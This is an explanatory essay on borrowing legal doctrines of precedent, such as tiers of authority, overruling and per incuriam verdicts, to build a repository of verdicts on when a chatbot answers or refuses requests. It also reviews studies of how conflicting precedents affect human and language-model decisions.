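Another reply is to require reviewers to apply the distinctions they draw to later cases. If custody justifies the refusal in Case B, the reviewer must also refuse the next person who has a close deadline in a custody dispute, names the jurisdiction and cannot afford a lawyer, because her case for an answer is weaker than the one in B. A reviewer who would want to answer her should reconsider the distinction.

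This works only if the distinction is general enough to apply again. "A custody hearing about twins in Ohio" would separate B from A, but it might never match another case, so proposing it would not commit the reviewer to anything later. "A dispute over a child" would cover more cases, and "a decision that is hard to reverse" would cover so many that A might fall under it too. Courts also have to choose how general to make a distinction. After a court held a manufacturer liable for a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer, later judges had to decide whether the ruling covered drinks, consumables or anything that could injure people if badly made.

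Reviewers don't have to wait for suitable new cases. HYPO's developers had it change the facts of real cases to create hypothetical ones, and reviewers can test a distinction as they would test a missing fact, this time by varying both cases. In the custody example, adding the factor to A and removing it from B gives two new cases, and the distinction predicts a verdict for each:

| Version | Factors | Verdict if custody justifies the distinction |
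|---|---|---|
| A, no custody dispute | a1, r1 | answer |
| A, with a custody dispute | a1, r1, r2 | refuse |
| B, no custody dispute | a1, a2, a3, r1 | answer |
| B, with a custody dispute | a1, a2, a3, r1, r2 | refuse |

The judges who decided A and B should see the two new versions, and so should some people who don't know about the contradiction and have no reason to defend either verdict. If they answer A even with a custody dispute, custody doesn't justify refusing B, where the case for answering is stronger. If they refuse B even without the dispute, custody is probably a plausible excuse for the refusal and not its real cause. In either case A and B still contradict each other, and one of the two verdicts has to change unless someone finds a better distinction.

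## Ranking the judges and overruling earlier verdicts

If nobody can find a good distinction between Cases A and B, the repository has to overrule one of the two verdicts. Courts usually settle such conflicts by rank and date. A lower court follows a higher one, and a later decision replaces an earlier one if the later court had the power to overrule it. A repository can copy this by sorting its judges into *tiers* of authority, such as an expert panel above crowd workers.

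### From conflicting precedents to one verdict

In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio and colleagues give a procedure for deciding a new case when precedents conflict:

1. Collect the relevant earlier cases, such as those that govern the new one under the a fortiori constraint.
2. Keep the verdicts of bodies that bind the decision-maker.
3. Remove any verdict that a later one has overruled.
4. Remove any verdict that the decision-maker's own body gave *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent.
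5. From what is left, take the verdicts of the highest body and follow the latest.

A later verdict overrules an earlier relevant one if it goes the other way and comes from a higher body, or from the same body if that body had the power to overrule itself when it gave the later verdict. Di Florio and colleagues record this power case by case because some courts, such as the UK Supreme Court, usually sit in a larger panel when they depart from their own decisions.

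Per incuriam verdicts are harder to find because nobody labels them. A program has to work out which precedent the judge should have followed, and that precedent may itself have been per incuriam. In an example based on the English courts, the Supreme Court overrules its own earlier decision and finds for the defendant. The Court of Appeal then ignores this ruling and finds for the plaintiff, so its verdict is per incuriam. In the next similar case, the Court of Appeal departs from its own last decision and finds for the defendant. This is legitimate because that earlier decision was per incuriam. The High Court, one level down, must then follow the newest Court of Appeal decision and find for the defendant.

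Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives exactly one verdict if at least one binding precedent survives the first four steps and no two surviving verdicts from the highest body are tied in time. They count decisions from the same day, or even the same week, as tied, because a judge can't follow a decision she hasn't had a chance to read.

Ties would be common in a case repository, where many crowd workers might rate thousands of variants in the same week. If two binding verdicts conflict, the procedure allows both "answer" and "refuse". The software could break the tie by timestamp, but a worker who submitted her verdict at 3:05 could not have known about one that arrived at 3:02.

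The procedure can also fail if two bodies are not ranked against each other. The 2024 version avoids this by requiring a ranking between any two bodies above the same court. Di Florio and colleagues drop this requirement in their 2025 modal logic. Under its definitions, if a panel of lawyers and a panel of doctors both bind the crowd but neither outranks the other, their conflicting verdicts both stand, whatever their dates.

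### Case X with a panel above the crowd

Suppose the panel's verdicts bind the crowd and also bind the panel itself, except when it sits in an enlarged form that can overrule its earlier verdicts. The verdict on Case X then depends on who decided A and B, and on who is deciding X:

| History | Crowd worker decides X | Ordinary panel decides X |
|---|---|---|
| The panel decided A; the crowd later decided B | answer | answer |
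| The panel decided A; the enlarged panel later decided B | refuse | refuse |
| The ordinary panel decided A and later B | refuse | answer |

If the panel decided A and the crowd later decided B, the crowd should have followed A. Its verdict in B was per incuriam, so A governs X. If the enlarged panel decided B, it overruled A, so B governs X.

In the last row, surprisingly, the crowd must refuse a request that the panel above it must answer. The ordinary panel had no power to overrule A, so its verdict in B was per incuriam. When the panel decides X, step 4 therefore removes B and leaves A. But step 4 only lets a body disregard its *own* mistakes, so it removes neither case for a crowd worker. Both come from the highest body, so the worker follows B, the later one.

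This difference comes from English law. In *Young v Bristol Aeroplane* (1944), the Court of Appeal held that it may disregard its own decisions if it made them per incuriam (through lack of care). But *Cassell v Broome* established that it can't disregard a House of Lords decision on that ground, probably because a lower court could then escape any precedent it disliked by declaring it mistaken.

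A crowd worker who receives a request with exactly Case A's factors must refuse it, even though the panel answered the same request, because Case B is relevant and more recent. A user could therefore get a different verdict just by having her request sent up to the panel.

The panel can repair this, but how fully depends on which case it decides. A and B require opposite verdicts on four combinations of factors, all with a1 and r1. If the ordinary panel rules "answer" on X, that verdict becomes the latest one for the two combinations that include a2, but the crowd must still refuse the other two. A new "answer" verdict on Case A's own factors would cover all four, and would overrule B altogether if the enlarged panel gave it.

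American practice suggests a different way to resolve contradictions. In *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint*, Broughton explains that when two rulings of the same supreme court conflict, lower courts generally follow the later one, on the assumption that the court meant to limit or overrule the earlier one. But when a federal appeals court faces two conflicting rulings of its own, it generally follows the earlier one, because three-judge panels hear most appeals and, in nearly all of these courts, can't overrule an earlier panel.

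The ordinary panel that decided B, like those three judges, had no power to overrule the earlier verdict, so a lower tier has little reason to assume that B replaced A. A repository could therefore change step 4 to remove per incuriam verdicts from every body, and the crowd would then answer X. The worry about lower courts judging their superiors is weaker here, because software can identify per incuriam verdicts from the factors, tiers and dates. But the software can be wrong if a factor is missing from the record. The panel may have refused B because of a custody dispute that nobody recorded, so someone should ask the panel before the software disregards its verdict.

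*Young v Bristol Aeroplane* also allows the Court of Appeal to choose which of its own two conflicting decisions to follow. This gives the court more freedom than the formal procedure does. A repository could give its panel the same choice.

### Overrulings that fail or go too far

An overruling verdict can itself be per incuriam. In Di Florio and colleagues' 2025 logic, such a verdict doesn't overrule anything, and the earlier precedent regains its force.

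Suppose a senior board sits above the panel, and crowd verdicts bind later crowd workers. The board has answered Case G, in which the asker has a question about procedure (a3) and a close deadline (r1). Crowd workers have answered Case A. The panel then refuses Case B, and this refusal would normally overrule A. But B contains a3, and every reason for refusing B is also present in G, so the panel should have followed G and answered B. Its verdict was per incuriam, and A is restored.

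Restoring Case A has a limited effect. A crowd worker who decides Case X must still refuse, because Case B comes from a higher tier and she can't disregard it. Case A matters again for requests that Case B doesn't cover, such as one from an asker who names the jurisdiction and has no close deadline.

In the logic, a verdict that goes against an overruled precedent also isn't per incuriam, provided the overruling came before the verdict and wasn't per incuriam itself.

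A valid overruling can remove more guidance than anyone intended. When the enlarged panel refuses Case B, A stops binding, even for people without a close deadline. B doesn't cover them, so four combinations of the original factors that A governed now have no precedent.

*Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) illustrates a narrower approach, in which a court can overrule a decision on one issue only. In its example, the highest of three courts overrules the middle court on one issue. The lowest court then ignores the highest court's ruling on another issue, so its decision is per incuriam on that issue. If an AI repository treated reliability and risk as separate issues, the panel could overrule Case A on whether the risk near a deadline is acceptable but keep it as a precedent for the view that naming the jurisdiction makes a reliable answer possible.

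### May a lower tier narrow a higher tier's verdict?

English courts can distinguish precedents they can't overrule, but Broughton argues that American lower courts have less freedom. They can point out that a higher court's rule doesn't cover the new case, but if the rule does cover it, they can't add an exception.

The US Supreme Court gives itself more freedom to modify its precedents. Its *Miranda* decision kept a suspect's answers out of his trial if the police had questioned him in custody without reading him his rights. In a later case, police chased an armed man through a supermarket, handcuffed him and asked where his gun was before reading him his rights. The Court added an exception to *Miranda* for immediate threats to public safety. On Broughton's account, a lower court would have had to apply *Miranda* without the exception, because the Supreme Court has said that lower courts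 must follow its precedents no matter how misguided they think those precedents are.

Suppose the panel answered Case A because the asker named the jurisdiction, and a crowd worker receives a similar request that also involves a custody dispute. If she may add exceptions, she can refuse because of the dispute. Under the stricter rule, only the panel can make exceptions, so until it does, she has to answer anyone who names the jurisdiction.

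This keeps the panel in control, but it can make compatible verdicts impose conflicting requirements on a later case. Suppose the panel also refused a request from someone who couldn't afford a lawyer, because custody was at stake. That case and Case A don't contradict each other, even under the reason model, because neither contains the other's reason. But if the next asker names the jurisdiction and has a custody dispute, the rule from A requires an answer and the rule from the other case requires a refusal. Broughton shows that such conflicts can occur under the stricter rule even when every court has obeyed it. If courts may add exceptions and respect the limits on doing so, their decisions never produce conflicting requirements.

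In Broughton's account, lower courts still have to use judgment in reading an ambiguous ruling and in deciding whether a vague term such as "excessive speed" fits the facts. Crowd workers would have similar discretion over whether a deadline counts as close.

Broughton's own model, which combines both kinds of constraint, is also more fragile than the five-step procedure. Di Florio and colleagues point out that if one stored decision violates the constraint from a higher court, Broughton's model can no longer require any particular verdict in a new case. Their procedure instead treats that decision as per incuriam. A repository with thousands of crowd verdicts will almost certainly contain a few violations, so it needs a method that still works when they occur.

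### Who belongs in which tier

The formal work starts from a given ranking, so a repository's designers have to justify their own. Expertise is a good reason to rank lawyers above crowd workers on whether a chatbot can state a filing deadline correctly, but a weaker reason to do so on how much risk an adult may take with her own court case. Designers could rank experts highest on reliability and a representative group of the public highest on acceptable risk, but they would then have to record the two judgments separately and say how they combine into one verdict.

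Authority can also come from how a body decides. All of an American appeals court's active judges usually sit together to overrule one of its three-judge panels. The full court's decision carries more authority because more judges have considered the question, not because they are wiser. A repository could have three experts decide ordinary cases and require the full group of 20 to overrule a verdict. This would avoid the awkward claim that some people's moral judgment is better than others'.

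The company that runs the chatbot will probably want the top tier for itself, since it may be liable for what the chatbot does. But if it can overrule any verdict without explanation, the panel is only an adviser. The company could instead commit to following the panel's verdicts except in narrow circumstances, such as when the law requires otherwise.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, is a real example of a separate body near the top. Under its charter, the Board's earlier decisions have "precedential value" and are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. They don't bind the Board, which can depart from an earlier decision without formally overruling it.

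In the 2025 logic, a body that isn't bound by its own verdicts overrules an earlier verdict whenever it decides against it. If a repository's panel worked this way, the third row of the table would change. B would overrule A, so the crowd would have to refuse X, and the panel would be free to decide X either way. But a tired panel could then overrule a carefully considered verdict without noticing. It seems safer to count a departure as an overruling only if the panel says so.

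The chatbot probably belongs at the bottom of the ranking. In England, about 170 County Courts apply the precedents of higher courts but create none that bind anyone else. If the chatbot's daily responses had the same status, a mistaken response couldn't become a precedent for later ones.

### What an overruling entry should record

When the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas*, it had to deal with *Bowers v. Hardwick*, in which it had upheld a similar law in Georgia. It declared that *Bowers* "should be and now is overruled". An overruling in a repository should be equally explicit. The entry for Case A might look like this:

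| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Old verdict | Case A, "answer" |
| New verdict | Case B, "refuse" |
| Body and power | Enlarged panel, 20 members, 15 votes to 5 |
| Date | The day from which B binds |
| Scope | Acceptable risk only; A still binds on reliability |
| Reason | The panel had underestimated the harm from a wrong answer close to a deadline |
| Precedents considered | Case A and any other relevant panel verdicts |

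The vote and the composition of the panel show whether it had the power to overrule. The list of precedents helps later reviewers check whether the overruling was per incuriam. The reason for overruling matters because a verdict can be wrong from the start or become wrong when something changes. If the earlier panel misjudged the risk, other verdicts from the same period may contain the same mistake. If a court has since started granting automatic extensions, older verdicts may have been right when the judges gave them.

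An overruled verdict should stay in the repository with a label showing that it no longer binds. Deleting the entry would make the verdict impossible to restore if the overruling turned out to be per incuriam (made in ignorance of a relevant rule or precedent). Deletion would also make some later verdicts look unfounded, although they correctly followed the precedent in force at the time.

### Rechecking the verdicts that relied on it

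An overruling can leave other verdicts without support. The repository can find them only if it links each verdict to the precedents the judge followed. When the enlarged panel refuses Case B and overrules A completely, the software can list every verdict that relied on A, and every verdict that relied on one of those.

Some of these verdicts will now contradict B. Suppose a crowd worker relied on A to answer someone who named the jurisdiction, asked a procedural question and had a close deadline. She had a weaker claim to an answer than the asker in B, so a new request like hers must now be refused. Under the rule that a higher body's later verdict overrules a lower one's, B has already overruled the worker's verdict, and the software only has to label it as overruled.

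Other verdicts have lost their support without becoming wrong. For example, another worker may have relied on A to answer someone who named the jurisdiction and had no deadline, a request B doesn't cover. The software can check whether another binding precedent still requires an answer and, if one does, link to it instead. Otherwise a person needs to review the case, and the verdicts that the most later cases have relied on should be reviewed first.

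The software must also recompute which verdicts were per incuriam, because correcting one entry can restore or remove another. This is quick because whether a verdict was per incuriam depends only on earlier verdicts, so the software can go through the repository once in date order. With 1,000 entries, it compares at most 499,500 pairs.

Relabelling Case A changes what a chatbot finds when it searches the repository, but it doesn't undo the training of a model that already learned from the old verdict. The developer should also keep a record of which model versions were trained on Case A, and test whether they still respond as the old verdict required.

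### How reliably do people and software notice an overruling?

Lawyers have long had the problem of missing links. They use *citators*, services that show how later cases have treated an earlier one. *Is it a "Good" Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews Paul Hellyer's comparison of three American citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. The comparison covered 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs (15%), according to beSpacific's notice about the review.

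Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments in the sample, and BCite missed or mislabelled more than two thirds. Hellyer concluded that a lawyer's results depend mainly on which citator she uses. The publishers are more confident, as in the slogan "Shepardize® and be sure," quoted in LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019).

The true miss rates may be higher, because the sample leaves out negative treatments that all three services missed. But "negative treatment" also includes milder treatment than overruling, such as criticism, so a service that missed a third of negative treatments didn't necessarily miss a third of overrulings. Hellyer did find examples of the most serious errors in all three services.

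Language models may not reliably identify which legal claims have been overruled. Human annotators rejected about a quarter of the claims that Putta and colleagues' pipeline had marked as overruled.

A repository can avoid much of this work because it controls how its judges record verdicts, whereas citators have to interpret opinions that judges wrote for other purposes. A panel member who overrules Case A can select it from a list and fill in the form before the software accepts her verdict. The repository then needs detection mainly for verdicts that conflict with an earlier one without mentioning it. Di Florio and colleagues prove that if the repository uses the a fortiori constraint and has no ties in time, then whenever two surviving verdicts of the highest body require opposite results in a new case, at least one of them was per incuriam. The software can show both verdicts to the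 panel, which can then choose the one it stands by.

### How easy should overruling be?

Overruling corrects mistakes, but if it is too easy, people can't rely on any verdict. Broughton describes how the US Supreme Court weighs these concerns. The Court cites predictability, equal treatment and the interests of people who have arranged their affairs around a precedent as reasons to keep it. It is more willing to overrule a decision that was wrong, would cause harm or injustice if it stayed in force, or has proved hard for lower courts to apply. It generally wants a "special justification" before it overrules.

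Courts have changed their standards for overruling earlier decisions. The House of Lords had no power to overrule its own decisions from at least 1898 until 1966, when it gave itself that power in the Practice Statement.

Reliance is probably a weaker reason to keep a chatbot's precedents than a court's. Few people sign a contract or buy a house because they expect a chatbot to answer a certain type of question, although companies that build products on the chatbot may rely on its behaviour. Mistakes also spread faster, because a chatbot can apply a bad verdict to thousands of similar requests in a day. Both points favour making verdicts easier to overrule in a repository than in a court.

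Noise is a reason for caution about reconsidering verdicts. The kidney studies found that people don't always repeat their own choices on close calls. A panel that reconsidered its hardest cases every few months would therefore sometimes reverse itself for no good reason, and each reversal would set off another round of rechecks.

Requiring more than a bare majority to overrule a verdict would help prevent random reversals, but it would also block some justified ones. Suppose nine panel members reconsider a case, and each is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. They would overrule the old verdict half the time if a bare majority were enough, but only 9% of the time if seven votes were required. If a good new argument raised each member's chance of voting to overrule to 80%, they would overrule 98% of the time with a bare majority and 74% of the time with the seven-vote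 requirement. Members who discuss a case influence each other, so the real figures would differ, but the trade-off would remain.

A panel could lower the threshold for overruling a verdict when someone presents a new fact or argument, and keep it high when members just want to vote again. Lower tiers would also need a way to report bad verdicts. Since 1989, American lower courts have had to follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Court itself overrules it, even if they are fairly sure it will. If crowd workers and the chatbot follow the same rule, the panel's mistakes last until it hears about them. Workers should be able to flag panel verdicts that they follow but think are wrong, and the panel could reconsider the most flagged verdicts first.

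## Deciding a new case while contradictions remain

A panel may need weeks to decide whether to overrule Case A or Case B, but the asker in Case X has a deadline in days. Often the chatbot can follow whichever verdict has more authority or is more recent. But if crowd workers gave both verdicts in the same week, Di Florio and colleagues' procedure allows either response, and the chatbot needs another way to choose.

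### Adding no new conflict

In Horty's reason model, a new decision must leave the repository consistent, which is impossible once the repository contains a contradiction. Even a question about a parking fine, unrelated to A or B, would have no permissible verdict. Horty therefore suggested a weaker rule, which Canavotto worked out in detail. Under this rule, the judge may leave the old conflicts in place but must not add new ones.

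A conflict here is a pair of reasons ranked both ways. The judge in Case A ranked a1 above r1, and the judge in Case B ranked r1 above a1, a2 and a3 together. The repository therefore contains four sets of reasons ranked both above and below r1: a1 alone, a1 with a2, a1 with a3, and all three. A new decision breaks the rule only if it adds another conflict.

Nobody has to list all these sets to apply the rule. Suppose a judge wants to give a new case a certain verdict for a certain reason. Canavotto looks for two kinds of stored case:

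- A *defeater* has the opposite verdict. It contains the judge's reason, and its own reason is present in the new case.
- A *supporter* has the same verdict. Its reason is part of the judge's reason, and it contains every opposing factor that the new case contains.

The rule forbids a decision exactly when the decision has at least one defeater and no supporter. To show the difference this makes, we can add a factor a4 that favors answering, "the court's own website publishes the answer", and a Case Y with the factors a1, a2, a3, a4 and r1.

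| Possible decision | Defeater | Supporter | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X because of a1 | B | A | Yes |
| Answer X because of a2 alone | B | none | No |
| Refuse X because of r1 | A | B | Yes |
| Answer Y because of a1 | B | A | Yes |
| Refuse Y because of r1 | A | none | No |

The chatbot may either answer or refuse X. Either verdict creates another contradictory pair, with Case B if it answers and with Case A if it refuses, but the repository already ranked the reasons involved both ways. The chatbot has to answer Y, because the judge in Case B never had to weigh the deadline against a4, so her refusal can't support refusing Y. If the judge in Y gives a4 as her reason for answering, her decision has no defeater.

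Canavotto has a tax example that works the same way. A man who has moved abroad wants to change his tax domicile. He has a permanent job in the new country but has spent only a month there, and he loses because of the short stay. A woman with the same job and short stay has also opened a bank account there, and she wins because of the job. These decisions conflict. A third person has the same job and short stay but still owns a house in his home country. He must lose, because the first case established that the job isn't enough and the house makes his claim weaker than the woman's.

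Canavotto proves that the rule never requires both verdicts at once, however many contradictions the repository contains. If the rule forbade both verdicts on some case, even when the judge gives every factor on her side as her reason, then refusing would have a defeater. This would be an answered case that contains all the new case's refuse-factors and whose reason is present in the new case. But any such case also supports answering, so the rule would allow answering after all.

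The judge must answer if only "answer" precedents apply, and refuse if only "refuse" precedents apply. If both kinds apply, or neither does, she may do either. Checking one proposed answer against 600 answered and 400 refused cases takes at most 1,600 comparisons between sets of factors.

The rule keeps a contradiction from spreading to cases like Y, but it doesn't help with X. When the judge is free to decide either way but can't avoid contradicting some precedent, Canavotto suggests counting each decision's defeaters and supporters. One decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. For X, each decision has one defeater and one supporter. If the repository also contained a second answered case with exactly X's factors, refusing would have two defeaters and one supporter, so answering would be better. Canavotto leaves open what to do when one reason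 for answering beats refusing and another doesn't.

Counting precedents also creates a feedback problem if the repository stores tie-breaks as new cases. Suppose the repository has one case for answering a request and one for refusing it, and the chatbot tosses a coin, answers, and stores the result as a precedent. The next time the same request comes in, the count is two to one for answering, but only because of the coin toss. The count should exclude responses that the chatbot gives while a contradiction is unresolved.

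### Abstaining, counting and weighting

In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray tested several ways of using conflicting precedents. The most cautious method gives a verdict only if all the applicable precedents agree, and otherwise abstains. It gives a verdict in exactly the cases where Canavotto's rule leaves no choice. Another method counts the applicable precedents on each side and abstains only if there is a tie or there are none.

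Their own method weights each precedent by its reliability, which they estimate from other decided cases. Whenever a precedent applies to another case, they check whether the court reached the same verdict. If Case A applied to ten other cases and eight of them had the verdict "answer", its reliability would be 80%. The method then combines the precedents like this:

log(odds of "answer") = (1 − K) log(p / (1 − p)) + Σ log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) − Σ log(θⱼ / (1 − θⱼ))

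Here p is the share of all past verdicts that are "answer", K is the number of precedents that apply, and θ is the reliability of each. The first sum covers the "answer" precedents and the second covers the "refuse" precedents.

For Case X, suppose that half of all past verdicts are "answer", that A is reliable 80% of the time and that B is reliable 60% of the time. The first term is zero because the two verdicts are equally common. A gives odds of 4 to 1 (0.8 to 0.2) in favour of answering, and B gives odds of 1.5 to 1 (0.6 to 0.4) in favour of refusing. The combined odds are 4 to 1.5 in favour of answering, a probability of about 73%.

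The first term matters when one verdict is more common. If 70% of all verdicts are "answer", an "answer" precedent that agrees with other cases 70% of the time adds no information. Each precedent's reliability already includes this base rate, so combining K precedents would count it K times. The first term removes the K − 1 extra counts. If the base rate is 70% and the reliabilities of A and B stay the same, the probability of answering X drops to about 53%.

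Weighting precedents prevents many weak ones from outvoting a strong one. Suppose five "answer" precedents each agree with other cases only half the time, and one "refuse" precedent agrees 90% of the time. A simple count favors answering five to one. If both verdicts are equally common, the formula gives the five weak precedents no weight, and refusing has a probability of 90%.

The full method also accounts for the amount of evidence behind each reliability. Eight agreements out of ten and 800 out of 1,000 both give 80%, but the first figure is much less certain. Morello and colleagues therefore represent each reliability as a range of possible values, draw from it many times, and average the resulting probabilities.

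One weakness of the formula is that it treats precedents as independent evidence. An answered case with Case A's factors and an answered case with X's are not independent, because the first applies to every request that the second applies to. The researchers reduce this double counting by keeping only the closest precedent in each such chain. That wouldn't prevent double counting when a hurried crowd worker refused four variants with different factors, since none of the four need be part of a chain.

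A more serious problem for a case repository is that "reliability" here means agreement with other verdicts. If an expert panel carefully decides to answer one case, and crowd workers carelessly refuse most of the cases that the panel's verdict applies to, that verdict will look unreliable. Estimating reliability from panel verdicts alone would avoid this, but it would leave far fewer cases to learn from.

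### The vehicle-stop experiment

Morello and colleagues tested these methods on 201 decisions by US courts about drivers whom police had stopped and suspected of carrying drugs. Each court decided whether the officer had enough grounds for suspicion to detain the driver longer. Annotators had marked which of 18 factors were present, such as nervous behaviour or a refusal to consent to a search. All 18 favour a finding of suspicion, and the courts made that finding in about 62% of the cases.

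The decisions often conflict. Some courts found suspicion when the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, and others found none when that factor and more were present. Part of the conflict probably comes from missing detail, because the same factor covers both a strong smell of marijuana and a few syringes, and the smell is better evidence.

The researchers randomly split the cases 30 times, each time using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They measured performance with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The F1 score for a verdict combines the share of a method's predictions of that verdict that are right with the share of cases with that verdict that it finds. To compare the methods on all cases, they replaced each abstention with "suspicion", the more common verdict. They also tested a random forest, a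 standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

| Method | Cases decided | Macro-F1 on those cases | Macro-F1 with abstentions filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on any conflict | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Count precedents | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Weight by log-odds | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

The differences in the last column are too small to show which method is best. Each test set had only about 40 cases, so a single verdict changed accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. If macro-F1 changed by the same amount as accuracy, the gap between counting and log-odds would be less than one case out of all 201, and the gap between log-odds and the random forest would be about three. Morello and colleagues report averages without margins of error, and their 30 random splits are not independent experiments because they reuse the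 same 201 cases.

They suspect that the advantage of log-odds is larger than it appears in these data. Courts found suspicion in many of the borderline cases, so a method that leans toward finding suspicion scores better. They expect a clearer lead on other data, but that remains to be tested.

Abstaining leaves about 313 of every 1,000 requests undecided but scores higher on the rest, partly because they are easier. That would suit a repository whose staff can decide the remaining cases. If nobody is available and the chatbot falls back on a default response, abstaining loses its advantage.

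Another reason to prefer log-odds is that its explanations cite fewer precedents, an average of 2.5 per decision compared with 6.1 for a related method that lets every applicable precedent vote. In one case with four factors, including the driver's nervousness, refusal of consent and inconsistent answers, two precedents pointed to suspicion and one pointed against it, so counting gave the wrong verdict. Log-odds gave the right verdict because one of the two precedents for suspicion was redundant and the other was less reliable than the precedent against it.

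Macro-F1 generally rose when the researchers accepted only the method's more confident predictions. Many of the cases it was unsure about had precedents on only one side, and it was confident about several that had precedents on both sides. A repository that sends people only the cases with conflicting precedents could therefore miss some that the method is unsure about.

### Case law grounding

All of these methods need lists of factors, but Chen and Zhang's method, described in the 2025 version of *Case Law Grounding*, works directly on text. For each new case, the software retrieves the 15 past cases with the closest embeddings, and a person or a language model selects the relevant precedents among them. The new case gets the most common verdict among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, it gets the verdict of the closest precedent on the tied sides.

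Chen and Zhang compared this with applying written rules. In one task, people decided whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The 95 participants came from the relevant communities or had experience of toxic posts similar to that of the original raters. Accuracy meant agreement with the moderators' decisions or with the group's average rating.

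| Group | Gain for people (points) | Gain for a language model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large, but the human ones come from little data. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch, with a target of three people for each method. If you correct for testing five groups, at most one of the human gains stays statistically significant. The results for the language model, a 2024 version of GPT-4, are more robust. A newer model might apply the written rules more accurately, which would shrink the gap.

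Much of the gain for human participants depended on making the precedents binding. After selecting precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the most common verdict among those precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules, because people departed from the precedents they had selected.

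The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Free verdicts beat the written rules by 20 points, while binding precedents made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because the community's moderators are lenient about ambiguous comments, but they don't have enough data to check. This exception is a concern for a repository of moral cases, although the participants were moderating comments and not judging the conflicts themselves.

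The method relies on past verdicts being a reliable guide. The test depends on this too, because it measures agreement with decisions by the same group. A high score therefore shows that the method reproduces a community's judgments, including its mistakes. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that courts would treat conflicting precedents as a reason to deliberate further, whereas their method takes a vote.

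If the software retrieved only A and B for Case X and the model marked both as relevant, the vote would be tied. The verdict would then depend on which case's text was closer to the new message, so a user could change it by rephrasing her question. Retrieving more cases makes this less likely. Chen and Zhang found that accuracy was erratic with only the closest one or three cases and levelled off between three and ten or more, depending on the group.

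### When the examples in a prompt conflict

In Chen and Zhang's test, the language model judged the relevance of each precedent in a separate prompt, and ordinary software counted the verdicts. Many systems would probably put all the retrieved cases into one prompt instead and ask the model for a response. The model would then have to deal with the conflict itself, and recent experiments suggest it may do so badly.

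In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models a few worked examples of an unknown rule and asked them to apply it. In one task, the models had to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. Changing one example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when there were seven correct examples alongside the changed one.

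When the altered example caused Qwen3-4B to switch from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the altered rule 81% of the time, so the errors weren't just confusion. The position of the altered example also mattered, although a good reasoner would give all the examples equal weight. Measurements inside the models showed that the middle layers represented both rules and that the answer was determined only in the late layers. Switching off a few of the components involved raised accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms.

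These models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and could not do the tasks without the examples. A large chatbot's training already influences when it answers legal questions, so one odd precedent might affect it less. Noisy examples are not always harmful. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), models trained on artificial classification problems still classified new items correctly when 20% or even 40% of the examples in their context had the wrong label.

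The closest test to a repository with contradictory near-copies is in *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025). A model with 8 billion parameters received 16 examples of general-knowledge questions, and four of the questions appeared with both a right and a wrong answer. The contradictions hurt ordinary prompting more than the paper's own method, which converts examples into small additions to the model's weights. Contradictory moral verdicts could be harder for a model to resolve, because a knowledge question has a right answer that the model may already know.

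The facts of past cases also affect a model's decisions, and Yao and colleagues found that they pushed decisions in the opposite direction from the stored verdicts. When the recorded decisions were hidden, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request 26 percentage points less often after seeing three past requests that deserved approval than after seeing three that deserved denial. One explanation is that the new request looks weak next to stronger ones. For example, a customer who has played a game for three hours compares badly with three customers who played for less than two.

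The two effects add up in an unfortunate way:

| Three past cases shown to DeepSeek | New requests approved |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Deserved approval, recorded as approved | 44% |
| Deserved denial, recorded as denied | 29% |
| Deserved approval, recorded as denied | 6% |
| Deserved denial, recorded as approved | 74% |

The precedents had the most extreme effects when the recorded decision didn't fit the facts. Contradictory cases in a repository have a similar mismatch. Judges refused Case B, though the reasons to answer it were strong, and answered Case A, though the reasons were weaker. If the pattern carries over, either case alone could have an unusually large effect on X. Yao and colleagues didn't test prompts containing both kinds, so it is unclear whether the effects would cancel out.

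More reasoning helps somewhat. On a set of fictional policies, switching the recorded decisions changed DeepSeek's approval rate by 55 points without extended thinking and by 38 points with it. Part of that difference may be because the model approved less often overall with extended thinking, which left less room for approvals to fall.

A model's own earlier responses can also act like precedents. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models review code, moderate posts and judge nutrition questions, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on items the models were unsure about, which are the items where a repository is most useful. Deciding each request in a new conversation is therefore safer.

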